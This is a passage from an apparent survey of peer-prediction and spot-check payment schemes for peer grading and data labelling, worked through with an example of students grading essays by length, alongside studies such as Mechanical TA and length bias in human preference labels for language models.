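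Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, add that the candy players saw only payoffs, with no prompt to be truthful. The EPFL students, by contrast, worked through an example in which everyone reported correctly. Group size probably also matters, since three people who see each other's claims can converge more easily than a hundred workers who never meet.

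Showing people the payoffs does not always lead them to collude. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment on peer betting, in which people bet on what others will answer. Participants had to work out which of two boxes the experimenter had chosen, and could do an unpaid task to see a marble drawn from it. They received a full explanation of the payments but no hint that honesty was the best strategy. People betting on each other's answers did more unpaid tasks than people paid a flat fee, though fewer than people betting on the true answer. The extra effort made their answers more accurate.

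### Length and formatting in human preference labels

Whether graders would converge on length also depends on how much they already rely on it. The best evidence comes from the labels that developers use to train language models, which people produce by comparing or rating several responses to the same request. These raters are not taking part in peer prediction, so their labels reflect what they favor when they are not rewarded for agreeing.

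Longer responses tend to get higher ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest link to the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, while one with a standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher. An earlier survey of the raters measured how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, but did not cover length or formatting.

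These effects are small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst response to a prompt. The formatting figure may also be low because the dataset concentrates on values and controversial topics. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found much less structured formatting in this dataset than in general chatbot comparisons.

Professionals seem to favor length too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. In 300 comparisons with the lengths reversed, about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. The researchers caution that this need not be bias, and a longer legal analysis may well cover more of what a client needs.

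The evidence on formatting is thinner. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had two people compare 30 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair formatted with headings, bullets and bold text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but random choices would favor it at least that often about one time in five. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did.

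*Style over Substance* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which people chose between written descriptions of emotions. A predictor that knew only the descriptions' lengths scored 56 out of 100, little better than guessing. But almost no signal remained in the labels once the researchers removed style as a whole, so a rater can favor a familiar style without favoring length.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. How easy a feature is to notice also seems to matter. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to responses were less sensitive to length than people who read them.

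Raters may not all count length as a merit. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, and that those who asked for shorter answers gave it less weight. This would make length a weaker convention than it is in the running example.

Few researchers have measured agreement on both surface features and substance. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) comes close, and found more agreement on which text answered the request better (0.779) than on which had the better style. But "style" in that paper meant how well a text imitated a particular author, which takes careful reading to judge.

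The preference studies found that many raters lean mildly toward length, not that a minority report length outright, so they don't show which side of the running example's tipping point a class would start on.

### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment appears to have given paid raters both an easy signal and one that takes effort under a multi-task rule. Faltings and colleagues came closest to providing the easy signal with their false hint of 60 devices. But they paid for a single task, and the hint did not depend on the photo, so repeating it would earn nothing under a multi-task rule. The EPFL course used a multi-task rule, but the researchers did not look for a shared surface feature. The peer-betting experiment made people work for their signal and gave them no easier alternative.

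In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated coordination on signals that carry little information. They used three million peer assessments from the online-course platform edX, so the students in the data had not been responding to the payments being studied.

A direct test would be to pay students by the bonus-penalty score for grading essays whose length is unrelated to their quality. The experiment would need several rounds, with feedback on earnings, and a comparison group paid a flat fee. If the theory is right, the grades given by students paid by the score would follow length more closely over time and agree less with those of expert graders.

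## Checking a few essays against a teaching assistant's grade

A payment rule that uses only students' reports cannot distinguish careful grading from grading by essay length, but a teaching assistant who reads some of the essays can. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown call the assistant's grade a trusted report, meaning an evaluation from someone with no stake in the payment. It may contain errors as long as it is unbiased. A spot check compares the grade a student gave with a trusted report on a randomly chosen essay. They asked whether a teacher who can make spot checks should also pay students for agreeing with each other, and concluded that she should not, because those payments make coordination on length more attractive and she then needs more checks to outweigh it.

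### Two ways to use trusted grades

In both of the schemes they compare, the assistant checks each essay with the same probability, whatever grades the students gave it. When the assistant checks an essay, the teacher pays its graders according to how well they agree with the assistant. The schemes differ in what she pays for the other essays:

- Under the hybrid scheme, she pays for unchecked essays by peer prediction, for example by the bonus-penalty score.
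- Under the peer-insensitive scheme, she pays a fixed amount for every unchecked essay, whatever grade the student gave it.

For checked essays, Gao and colleagues use the bonus-penalty score with the assistant in the place of the other student.

In the running example, suppose that the assistant never makes a mistake and that the teacher pays $5 times the score for every essay, checked or not. A careful grader matches the assistant on 80% of checked essays and on 50% of unrelated ones, so she scores 0.30 and earns $1.50. A grader who reports length matches the assistant on 70%, scores 0.20 and earns $1.00. For unchecked essays, the hybrid scheme pays what students earned without any checks:

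| Situation | Pay for a checked essay | Pay for an unchecked essay, hybrid | Pay for an unchecked essay, peer-insensitive | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads | $1.50 | $0.90 | Fixed | $0.05 |
| Everyone reports length | $1.00 | $2.50 | Fixed | $0 |
| One student reads, the rest report length (her pay) | $1.50 | $0.60 | Fixed | $0.05 |

### The minimum check rate without peer prediction

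Under the peer-insensitive scheme, a student earns the same fixed amount for an unchecked essay whether she reads it or not. Only the checked essays affect her choice. Reading earns her 50 cents more on each of them and costs her 5 cents on every essay, because she does not know which ones the assistant will check. She breaks even when the assistant checks 10% of the essays:

minimum check rate = cost of reading ÷ (honest pay when checked − best pay without reading when checked) = $0.05 ÷ ($1.50 − $1.00) = 10%

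The size of the fixed payment cancels out, and nothing her classmates do changes her pay. Above 10%, reading and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is her best choice whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, in which honesty is best only if the others are honest too.

### Why the hybrid scheme needs more checks

Under the hybrid scheme, students can still earn $2.50 for each unchecked essay if they all report length. The teacher can check so often that a student gains by reading even when nobody else does, so that reporting length is no longer an equilibrium. Or she can leave that equilibrium in place and check often enough that an honest class earns more than one that reports length.

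To make a lone student read, the gain on checked essays has to cover the 5 cents of effort and also what she gives up on unchecked essays by no longer agreeing with her classmates, which is $1.90 ($2.50 − $0.60). At a check rate of p, she breaks even when

0.50p = 0.05 + 1.90(1 − p)

This gives a rate of about 81%. For the honest class to earn more, the gain on checked essays has to cover the effort and the $1.60 by which length reporters out-earn honest graders on unchecked essays ($2.50 − $0.90). The break-even rate is about 79%. The teacher needs only one of these two conditions to hold, so she has to check at least 79% of the essays. In a class that hands in 200, the assistant would grade 158, compared with 20 under the peer-insensitive scheme.

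The general proof has the same form. Without peer prediction, the gain on checked essays has to cover only the effort of reading, but with it, the gain also has to cover whatever students lose on unchecked essays by being honest. If that loss is zero or more, the teacher needs at least as many checks as without peer prediction. So Gao and colleagues need to assume only that, if reading took no effort and the assistant checked nothing, reporting the cheap signal would be an equilibrium that rewards every student at least as much as honesty does.

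If the teacher pays $1 times the agreement score for unchecked essays instead of $5, the hybrid scheme needs checks on about 45% of the essays. As that pay approaches zero, the required rate falls toward 10%, and at zero the two schemes are the same.

### The payment rules that the result covers

Gao and colleagues went through the universal payment rules they knew of and found that all of them meet the condition, assuming that the cheap signal is spread evenly over the possible grades. The rules fall into three groups:

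- Rules that pay for matching on a single task, either equally for every answer or, as in a 2012 version of the Peer Truth Serum, more for rarer answers.
- Rules that use several tasks, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, its extension by Shnayder and colleagues, and rules by Kamble and colleagues and by Radanovic and Faltings.
- Rules that also ask students to predict each other's grades, including several that build on Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum. For these, the proof also requires that the formula for scoring predictions treat all answers alike.

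The theorem is worded "at least as many" checks because ties are possible. Gao and colleagues calculate that the 2012 Peer Truth Serum pays an honest class exactly as much as a class that reports the cheap signal. The honest class is then worse off only by the cost of effort, so the bound for the hybrid scheme is no higher than the rate without peer prediction.

The assumption of an even spread matters. If 95% of the essays counted as long, students who reported length would agree almost as often on unrelated essays as on shared ones, so they would score only 0.095, compared with 0.18 for honest graders. If length were the only low-effort signal, honest grading would score highest even without any checks, and peer prediction would help. Students could still coordinate on an evenly spread feature such as title letters, but probably only if they discussed it first.

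### What if honesty only has to be an equilibrium?

The comparison also depends on what the teacher wants. Gao and colleagues require honesty to be the equilibrium with the highest reward. A teacher might be satisfied if honesty were just an equilibrium, expecting a class that starts out honest to stay honest. In the running example, honesty is an equilibrium under the bonus-penalty score with no checks, whereas the peer-insensitive scheme still needs a 10% checking rate.

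If reading is harder and costs 40 cents an essay, the peer-insensitive scheme needs checks on 80% of the essays. Under the hybrid scheme, a student with honest classmates gains 50 cents by reading a checked essay and 30 cents by reading an unchecked one, so checks on 50% are enough. Here peer prediction saves the assistant a good deal of work, though a class that reported length would still earn more than an honest one.

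How safe it is to check only a few essays depends on how many students skim from the start. Under the hybrid scheme, checking 10% of the essays raises the tipping point, the share of skimmers beyond which a class drifts toward reporting length, only from about 11% to about 14%. Under the peer-insensitive scheme, checking slightly more than 10% removes the tipping point. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, argue that classes may need this stronger guarantee because some students will almost surely not make the effort.

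### Paying more for checked essays

Gao and colleagues count only the assistant's work and treat the payments as free, which suits grades, points and badges. But the check rate depends heavily on how much the teacher pays for a checked essay. In this table, unchecked essays under the hybrid scheme still pay $5 times the score:

| Pay for a checked essay | Peer-insensitive scheme | Hybrid, honest class earns more | Hybrid, length equilibrium disappears |
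|---|---|---|---|
| $2 × score | 25% | 92% | 93% |
| $5 × score | 10% | 79% | 81% |
| $10 × score | 5% | 63% | 67% |
| $50 × score | 1% | 25% | 28% |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that holding this pay fixed is "extremely restrictive", because a teacher can make the check rate as low as she likes by paying more. This is true, and the lower rate need not cost more on average. Suppose she adds 1 to every score, so that no one ever owes her money, and pays nothing for unchecked essays. At $5 and a 10% check rate, honest graders average 65 cents an essay. At $50 and a 1% check rate, they still average 65 cents, and the assistant does a tenth of the work. But students would then be paid for at most one essay in a hundred on average, and they would have to believe that the checks took place.

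Larger rewards do not reverse the ranking, since the peer-insensitive scheme needs fewer checks in every row. There are also limits on raising rewards in a classroom because, as Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown point out, the effort of grading and the share of the course grade that depends on it are often fixed.

Xu and colleagues also object to adding up payments essay by essay. They prefer tournaments, which pay raters by the rank of their scores and usually motivate effort for less money. They measure a peer prediction rule by the share of tasks that an organizer with perfect knowledge of the answers would have to check to motivate raters equally well. In one simulation, 50 raters labeled 500 tasks with four possible answers, and the goal was to get 60% of full effort from them. Paying for simple matches did better than checking 60% of the tasks, and Correlated Agreement did slightly worse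 than checking 50%.

These are large savings, but the simulated raters had no low-effort signal, such as essay length, to report. Those who made less effort gave more random answers, independently of each other, and everyone reported honestly. That explains how simple matching could do so well, although it pays the most when everyone gives the same answer. A tournament would probably not stop students from reporting length either. If the total prize is fixed, a class that reports length shares the same money as an honest class for less effort. If only one student reads the essays, she agrees less with her classmates and ranks near the bottom.

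Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to this assumption. They note that Gao and colleagues' condition in effect assumes that peer prediction does not reduce the number of checks needed, so the conclusion is not surprising. But Gao and colleagues showed that published rules meet the condition when students share a signal that takes little effort to observe. Xu and colleagues accept that this could be a very strong criticism of peer prediction, because many real tasks have such signals. They give the example of people who label language model responses, who can judge much more easily whether a response sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

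### When checks fail too

Spot checks work only if careful graders agree with the assistant noticeably more often than skimmers do. Gao and colleagues assume this when they require that a student would rather read an essay than skim it if they know the assistant will check it.

The gap shrinks as length becomes a better guide to quality. If length matched quality on 75% of the essays instead of 70%, the peer-insensitive scheme would require the assistant to check 20% of them. At 79%, the assistant would have to check every essay. At 80%, length would match the assistant's grade as often as a careful reading does, and no amount of checking or pay would make students read.

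Gao and colleagues correctly note that a teacher would not want students to read the essays if the low-effort signal matched quality perfectly. But checks fail well before the signal is perfect. When length is right 79% of the time, the teacher would still do better with the majority grade of three careful students than with length. A check misses this because it compares each student with the assistant separately and does not reward students for making their mistakes independently.

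The assistant's errors matter as well. An assistant who is only as accurate as a student, with independent mistakes, agrees with careful graders on 68% of the essays and with length on 62%. The peer-insensitive scheme then needs checks on about 17% of the essays and the hybrid on about 87%. An assistant who sometimes skims is much worse. If the assistant went by length on a fifth of the checked essays and graded the rest perfectly, reading would gain students only 2 cents per checked essay. That is less than the effort costs, so even checking every essay would not make them read. If the assistant skimmed slightly more often, students who reported length would earn more than careful ones on checked essays too.

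The way the teacher pays for a check can also defeat it. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown analyze a simpler payment, in which a student earns a fixed reward for matching the assistant and nothing otherwise. They consider students who, instead of reading, give every essay the same grade. The minimum check rate is

(cost of reading ÷ reward) ÷ (chance that two careful graders both give the rarer grade − chance that the first gives the commoner grade and the second the rarer one)

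In the running example, with a $5 reward and an assistant as accurate as a student, the required check rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.34 − 0.16), or about 6%. But if 90% of the essays are good, a student who always writes "good" disagrees with the assistant 10% of the time, while a careful student disagrees 16% of the time. The difference is then negative, so no check rate works. If we subtract a penalty for agreement on unrelated essays, as Gao and colleagues do, checking about 15% of the essays is enough to deter constant answers.

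### Mechanical TA

Wright and Leyton-Brown had already used spot checks in their teaching at the University of British Columbia. *Mechanical TA* (2015) describes the software that Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown built for a course on computers and society with about 70 students. The software let them set a short essay every week, which they say would have been impossible if assistants had graded every essay.

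Each student graded three classmates' essays anonymously on four criteria, with written reasons, and each essay received the median grade. Every student started in a supervised group, where assistants graded all the essays and marked the students' reviews. The grades students gave counted only once their reviews had earned high enough marks to move them to an independent group.

An independent student automatically received 100% for each review unless an assistant checked it, which corresponds to the fixed payment in the peer-insensitive scheme. But the system differed from the model in ways that probably made the checks more effective. The assistants marked the written reasons as well as the grades, which makes it harder to pass off a guess based on length as a judgment. If they found a poor review, they could mark the student's earlier ones and return the student to the supervised group.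 A student could therefore lose much more than the mark for one review after a single failed check, which has the same effect as a larger reward for checked essays.

Besides choosing essays at random for the assistants to check, the system selected every essay whose grade reached a threshold, because students might otherwise have avoided work by giving every essay a high grade. In the 2013 class the threshold was 80%, exactly the grade of an "acceptable" essay, which earned 16 points out of 20. The assistants therefore read every essay that students had graded acceptable or better, apparently a far larger share than the running example requires.

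Wright and colleagues report on classes from 2011 to 2013. In 2011, lenient standards let many unreliable graders into the independent group, and checks and appeals later sent many of them back. In 2013, the instructors added practice essays that assistants had already graded, with immediate feedback. Nearly a third of the students became independent after one assignment, all students were independent by the end of the course, and all but one of those promoted stayed independent. Midterm and final exam grades were clearly higher than in the two earlier years, but the grading guidelines had also become more detailed when the practice essays were added.

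Independent students wrote better reviews than supervised students, even among essays with similar grades. This supports the way the system sorted students, but it is weak evidence that the checks kept them honest, since only students who had already written good reviews became independent. The instructors did not run a class without checks for comparison or test whether grades correlated with length.

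Wright and colleagues say that students had surprisingly few concerns about fairness, and credit the visible role of the assistants. Dawson (2015) reports less positive attitudes to the system. Students found the practice essays helpful, but many still doubted their classmates' ability to grade, though the course staff were satisfied with it.

### Later versions of the system

In the next version, *Mechanical TA 2*, Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown (2021) include an option to reward students for grades close to the consensus on unchecked essays. They leave it off by default, citing Gao and colleagues' theorem that such rewards increase the number of checks needed. Of the five other grading systems they compare, three reward agreement with the consensus and none uses spot checks by assistants. They also report seeing students in their own classes respond to such incentives by giving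 high grades without much effort, though this is a teacher's observation rather than a measurement.

*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024), a later paper with a similar title, covers four offerings of the course between 2018 and 2022, each with 118 to 194 students and 11 assignments. The assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per offering, which is more than a fifth of the essays each time, even if every student handed in every one. They concentrated on essays with suspiciously high average grades, essays whose graders disagreed widely, and graders in the supervised group.

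Checking essays where graders disagree is a sensible way to find careless students, but it would miss a class that graded by length, because those students would agree with each other. Only random checks, or checks on essays with high grades, would catch them.

In the last two offerings, the system also estimated each student's effort and reliability with a statistical model. It used these estimates to weight the students' grades, decide who needed supervision and mark their grading. The model combines students' grades with the assistants', so a student's mark again depends partly on agreement with classmates. It treats giving every essay roughly the class average as a sign of low effort, but a student who gave long essays high grades and short ones low grades would not fit that pattern. If most of her classmates did the same, she would look reliable unless the assistants' grades contradicted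 theirs often enough.

Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown found that students' estimated dependability, which combines effort and reliability, rose by as much as 36% during a course. Students rated the fairness of their grades 3.25 out of 5 in the two offerings that used the model, compared with 2.7 in the two before it. Appeals fell from about one per student in 2018 to 0.57 in 2021 and 2022. They attribute the drop largely to a new option to report a single bad review. The rise in dependability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model itself produces the estimate, and students could also raise it by learning to agree on surface features.

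## Spreading a few trusted grades over many raters

A teaching assistant who checks 10% of the essays grades 20 in a class with 200 essays, but 10,000 in an online course with 100,000. Researchers have tried to use each trusted grade to evaluate more students, for example by using students the assistant has checked as the standard for others. They have also measured how strong an incentive the students' own reports can provide.

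### A tree of graders

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2016) describes a class of 83 students that used the researchers' peer-grading tool, CrowdGrader. More and more students gave the top grade to every submission they reviewed, and by the 13th assignment 60% did. The researchers' first remedy combined instructor checks and comparison with classmates. They estimate that if a review takes five minutes, each student needs an even chance that the instructor has graded one of the five submissions she reviews. The instructor must then grade 13 submissions in a class of 100, or about 130 in a class of 1,000.

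Before the change, 24.3% of students gave only top grades, compared with 11.3% on the 31 assignments where instructors graded some submissions. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that unjustified top grades effectively ceased, but more than a quarter of the top grades that instructors rechecked were off by more than 10%. Instructors chose whether to use the option, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

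For larger classes they propose a tree. Suppose every student grades five essays:

1. The assistant sits at the top, with five students below her. She grades one essay from each student's pile.
2. Each of those students has five more students below her, and her own pile consists of one essay from each of theirs.
3. The pattern repeats until the tree includes the whole class.
4. A student's pay depends on how well her grade for the shared essay matches the grade from the person above her. She does not know which of her five essays that is.

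The first three layers hold 5, 25 and 125 students, enough for a class of 155. A fourth layer raises the total to 780. The assistant grades five essays in either case.

The proof is by induction down the tree. The assistant grades honestly, so a student in the top layer does best by grading honestly too. A student in the second layer can work this out, so she expects an honest grade from above and has the same reason to be honest. The same reasoning applies to each layer below. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, whereas under the bonus-penalty score a class can also settle on guessing. Because only one of a student's five essays counts, the penalty for a careless grade has to be more than five times the effort it saves.

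Students make mistakes, so the standard could get worse with each layer. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, calculate the penalty that prevents this. If ε is the highest error rate the teacher accepts, and is below one half, the penalty for a mismatch has to be at least

essays per student × effort saved per unit of extra error, measured at ε ÷ (1 − 2ε)

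With this penalty, students in every layer keep their error rate below ε, however deep the tree is. With a smaller penalty, the error rate in some trees grows from layer to layer until it exceeds ε.

### Reporting length in the lower layers

Neither proof allows for a signal like essay length. De Alfaro and colleagues assume that a student's grade depends on a submission only through its quality, which rules out a class that grades by some arbitrary formula applied to the text. They think such a formula is implausible because students who lost marks would object, and they never saw one in CrowdGrader. This is a good argument against grading by the letters in a title but a weaker one against grading by length, which students can adopt without any agreement.

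When students can report length, the tree still works if reading raises a student's expected pay by more than the effort costs. In the running example, suppose the teacher pays $5 if a student's grade for the shared essay matches the grade from the level above, and reading five essays costs 25 cents of effort. A student in the top layer matches a perfect assistant 80% of the time if she reads and 70% if she reports length, so reading earns her 50 cents more on average. In the second layer, where the standard is another student's grade, the rates are 68% and 62%, so reading earns 30 cents more. The gain is the same in every layer below and still exceeds the 25 cents of effort, so students in all layers do better by reading and reporting honestly.

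If length matched quality on 74% of the essays instead of 70%, students in the top layer would gain 30 cents by reading, but those in the second would gain only 18 cents. Second-layer students would therefore report length, and so would everyone below them. In a class of 155, only five students would read. The teacher could prevent this by paying a little over $7 for a match.

Raising pay helps less if some students skim regardless of pay. At $5 a match, with length at 70% again, a second-layer student stops reading if she thinks the chance that the student above her reports length is above about 2%. Paying more raises that limit, but never above 14%, which is also the ceiling on the tipping point under the bonus-penalty score. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues allow for students who grade badly, as long as students are good enough on average and each student's mistakes are independent of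 those of the student above her. That independence fails when both students go by length, because they make the same mistakes.

Students must also know which layer they are in. In a class of 155 students who do not know their layer, each has a 3% chance of being directly below the assistant. If everyone else always writes the same grade, a student does best to write it too, and the whole class earns more than it would by being honest. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues prove that telling students their layer is enough to solve this, and that much less information would not be enough. Students need not know who is above them, and it is better if they do not, because if they knew, they could confer.

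Gao and colleagues see this condition as a drawback, because the teacher has to treat students differently from the start. A student in the top layer knows the assistant will check her, while the others have to trust the reasoning of everyone above them.

### Checks that depend on the grade

An assistant can also save work by checking some grades more often than others. Zarkoob and colleagues find the best way to do this when there are two possible grades. Students earn a fixed reward for matching the assistant, so they can earn it only when they are checked.

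Under this payment, no single check rate makes students read if 90% of the essays are good and the assistant is only as accurate as a student. The solution is to check the rarer grade more often:

- check rate for "good" = (cost of reading ÷ reward) × share of "bad" grades ÷ D
- check rate for "bad" = (cost of reading ÷ reward) × share of "good" grades ÷ D

Here, for two careful graders, D = P(both write "good") × P(both write "bad") − P(the first writes "good" and the second "bad")². With a $5 reward, the assistant checks 8% of "good" grades and 23% of "bad" ones. Always writing "good" then pays as much as always writing "bad." At slightly higher checking rates, reading is better than both, whatever the other students do.

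In Zarkoob and colleagues' own example, 80% of the assignments are good, graders are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading. The assistant has to grade half the assignments with a single check rate, but with separate rates she grades 18% if three students grade each assignment and 23% if ten do, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who gives the rarer grade. Separate rates don't reduce her grading when both grades are equally common, as in the running example.

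The assistant should sometimes ignore a grade she already has. If one student writes "bad" and she then checks, comparing the other students' grades with hers as well would give students who always write "good" extra chances to be right. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that this would make her do more work overall.

Their students have no signal like length. In the example with 90% good essays, if length matches quality on 70% of them, a student who reports length earns about 33 cents an essay, while one who reads carefully nets about 30. Both check rates would have to more than triple for careful reading to pay better. The teacher also has to know in advance how common each grade is.

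Teachers usually want to check high grades, and Zarkoob and colleagues designed Mechanical TA 2 so that instructors can replace its random checks with ones that target high grades. This makes sense if unchecked students get full marks for their grading, as they did in the original Mechanical TA, because a check can then only lower their marks. In the example, the two rates swap, so the assistant should check 23% of "good" grades and 8% of "bad" ones.

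### Measurement integrity

A payment rule that rewards honesty on average can still pay a careful grader less than a careless one through bad luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use "measurement integrity" to mean how reliably a rule gives higher scores to raters who submit better reports. One way to measure it is the correlation between scores and report quality.

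In a simulation, classes of 500 students graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and in how generously they graded, but all reported honestly. The simplest score penalizes a student by the squared distance between her grade and the submission's average grade, and after enough assignments its correlation with accuracy was nearly perfect. Most published peer prediction rules did worse than simply rewarding exact matches. The exceptions were two rules based on mutual information that first estimate each grader's bias and reliability with a statistical model.

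Grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, with 49 to 94 students each, gave noisier results but the same five best rules. The "true" grades in these data came partly from an algorithm that used the grades students gave each other, which probably favors scores based on the average.

The rules that measured accuracy best were also among the easiest to manipulate. Burrell and Schoenebeck had one simulated student at a time change her reports. Under the squared-distance score, she rose in the ranking by moving every grade halfway toward the usual average, or by giving every submission a 10 if many others did the same. Under one of the two model-based rules, none of the manipulations they tried moved her up on average, though that rule measured accuracy less well.

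Burrell and Schoenebeck leave cheap signals, such as an essay's length, to future work. If only one student in a class reads the essays and the others report length, the squared-distance score would rank her last, even though she is right on 80% of the essays and her classmates on 70%. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), which proposes another way to pay raters, warns that payments for effort may also be unfair to people who have little time or do not know the task well.

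### How many checks a score is worth

Xu and colleagues express the strength of a peer prediction rule as its Spot Check Equivalence. A value of 1 means the rule is as good as checking every task, 0.5 as good as checking half of them, and 0 no better than paying at random.

They calculate it either from measurement integrity or from sensitivity, which is how much a rater's average score changes with a small change in effort, relative to the spread of scores. They prove that both methods give the same equivalence if there are many raters and the scores and report quality follow bell curves. When raters compete in a tournament, a rule with a higher value gets the same effort for less money.

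The values for simple matching (over 60%) and Correlated Agreement (just under 50%) come from a simulation in which raters made 60% of full effort. They are much lower when everyone makes little effort, because a rater's score then depends on comparisons with noisy reports. Giving each rater more tasks doesn't change the value of simple matching, but it raises the value of Correlated Agreement and other rules based on mutual information, which have to estimate how reports are related.

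The simulated raters have no low-effort signal to share. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that under Gao and colleagues' assumptions the Spot Check Equivalence is 0, meaning peer prediction is worth no spot checks. If reading took no effort, a tiny check rate would be enough to make honesty an equilibrium, but peer prediction alone would still reward a class more for reporting the low-effort signal.

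Xu and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the value without knowing the right answers. The organizer replaces some of a rater's reports with random ones and records how far her score falls. This would not detect a class that reports length, because random changes to reports that otherwise agree perfectly would lower the score sharply, making the payment look like a strong incentive to work.

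### Hidden test questions

Companies that collect training data for AI often mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Each compared pairs of language model responses in nine tasks, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Half of the annotators had real golden questions, and the other half had "instructed" ones, which in survey research are items that tell people which answer to pick.

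Real golden questions identified the careful annotators better, which is plausible because following an instruction only shows that someone read it. But two questions are a weak test, because someone who guesses between two responses on each question gets both right a quarter of the time. The researchers judged the other seven answers by whether they matched the preferences of earlier annotators, so if those annotators leaned toward longer responses, the measure would count a preference for length as quality.

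As Zarkoob and colleagues describe it, a 2019 scheme by Goel and Faltings gives golden questions, whose answers are already known, to a small group of raters and uses their answers on other tasks to pay everyone else. This works only if each rater behaves the same way on every task. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues describe an earlier method that starts with a few golden questions and looks for other tasks on which workers who passed them agree. It turns these tasks into new golden questions by inserting common errors. If workers could pass the original questions by relying on length, the new ones could reward length too.

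De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues also object to golden questions because workers who compare notes can find the tasks they all received and make an effort only on those. This is easy for students in a class but would be harder for strangers on a crowd-work site, particularly if the organizer has many golden questions and varies them.

Choosing the golden questions carefully can also reduce the bonus the teacher has to offer. In the running example, suppose a student grades nine essays, which costs her 45 cents of effort, and earns a bonus if she is right about two essays with known grades. If the teacher picks the two at random, a student who reads gets both right 64% of the time and one who reports length 49%, so the bonus has to be more than $3. If the teacher instead picks a good essay and a bad one that are both long, a student who reports length always fails. Her best alternative to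 reading is then to guess, which succeeds 25% of the time, so a bonus of about $1.15 is enough. But to pick such a pair, the teacher has to know which shortcut the students are likely to use.

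## Paying separately for length, writing and quality

A teacher who can guess which shortcut her students will take when grading essays can also build that guess into the payment rule, and then she may not need trusted grades. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes paying graders separately for each thing they notice about an essay. Each observation earns money only for what it adds to what a quicker look would reveal, so students who report length as if it were quality earn nothing for quality.

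Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only rules that need no advance knowledge of the graders' signals, and here the teacher has to list those signals in order of effort.

### What careful graders know about skimmers

The proposal assumes that a rater who makes more effort, or knows more, also knows what a lazier or less expert rater would say. Kong and Schoenebeck's example asks which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, and people who know this also know that most others will say Florida. Similarly, a student who reads an essay closely will almost inevitably notice how long and how well written it is.

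In their model, the ways of looking at a task form an order. A grader who judges an essay's quality also learns its length and how well it is written, with no extra effort, while a skimmer learns only the length and the standard of writing. Earlier payment rules treat all signals alike, but an organizer can use this difference between graders to tell which signals take more effort and which take less. Graders report their own judgment and can add what someone in more of a hurry would have said, such as a grade based on the grammar or on the name at the top of the page.

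### Conditional mutual information

To pay for what a judgment adds, Kong and Schoenebeck use conditional mutual information, which measures how much Alice's reports tell about Bob's among tasks on which a third signal is the same. To calculate it, one sorts the essays into groups by the third signal, measures the mutual information between Alice's and Bob's reports within each group, and averages the results according to the size of the groups:

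I(X; Y | Z) = sum over z of P(Z = z) × I(X; Y | Z = z)

X stands for Alice's reports, Y for Bob's and Z for the third signal. If Alice and Bob both report length and Z is also length, all of Bob's reports within a group are the same. Alice's reports cannot help predict them, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

With three levels, Alice earns the sum of three amounts:

- weight for length × I(Alice's reports; Bob's length signal)
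- weight for writing × I(Alice's reports; Bob's writing signal | Bob's length signal)
- weight for quality × I(Alice's reports; Bob's quality signal | Bob's length and writing signals)

The teacher chooses the weights. She sorts the essays by Bob's low-effort signals rather than Alice's, so Alice cannot choose her comparison group by misreporting length.

### An essay with three signals

Kong and Schoenebeck work through an example with ten graders. Each essay is good or bad in quality, well or badly written, and long or short. Quality and writing usually go together. Of the essays, 40% are good and well written, 40% are bad and badly written, 10% are good but badly written, and 10% are bad but well written. Half the essays are long, whatever their quality. A grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time, and length every time. Graders make mistakes independently.

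They use the standard measure of mutual information, due to Claude Shannon, which is on a different scale from the total variation version in the earlier examples. It adds up, over all pairs of reports, how often the pair occurs times the logarithm of how much more often that is than chance would produce. Two graders who always agree about a feature that half the essays have share 0.6931, the natural logarithm of 2. The table shows how much a grader's signals tell about a second grader who has looked at everything:

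| What the grader looks at | About length | About writing, given length | About quality, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

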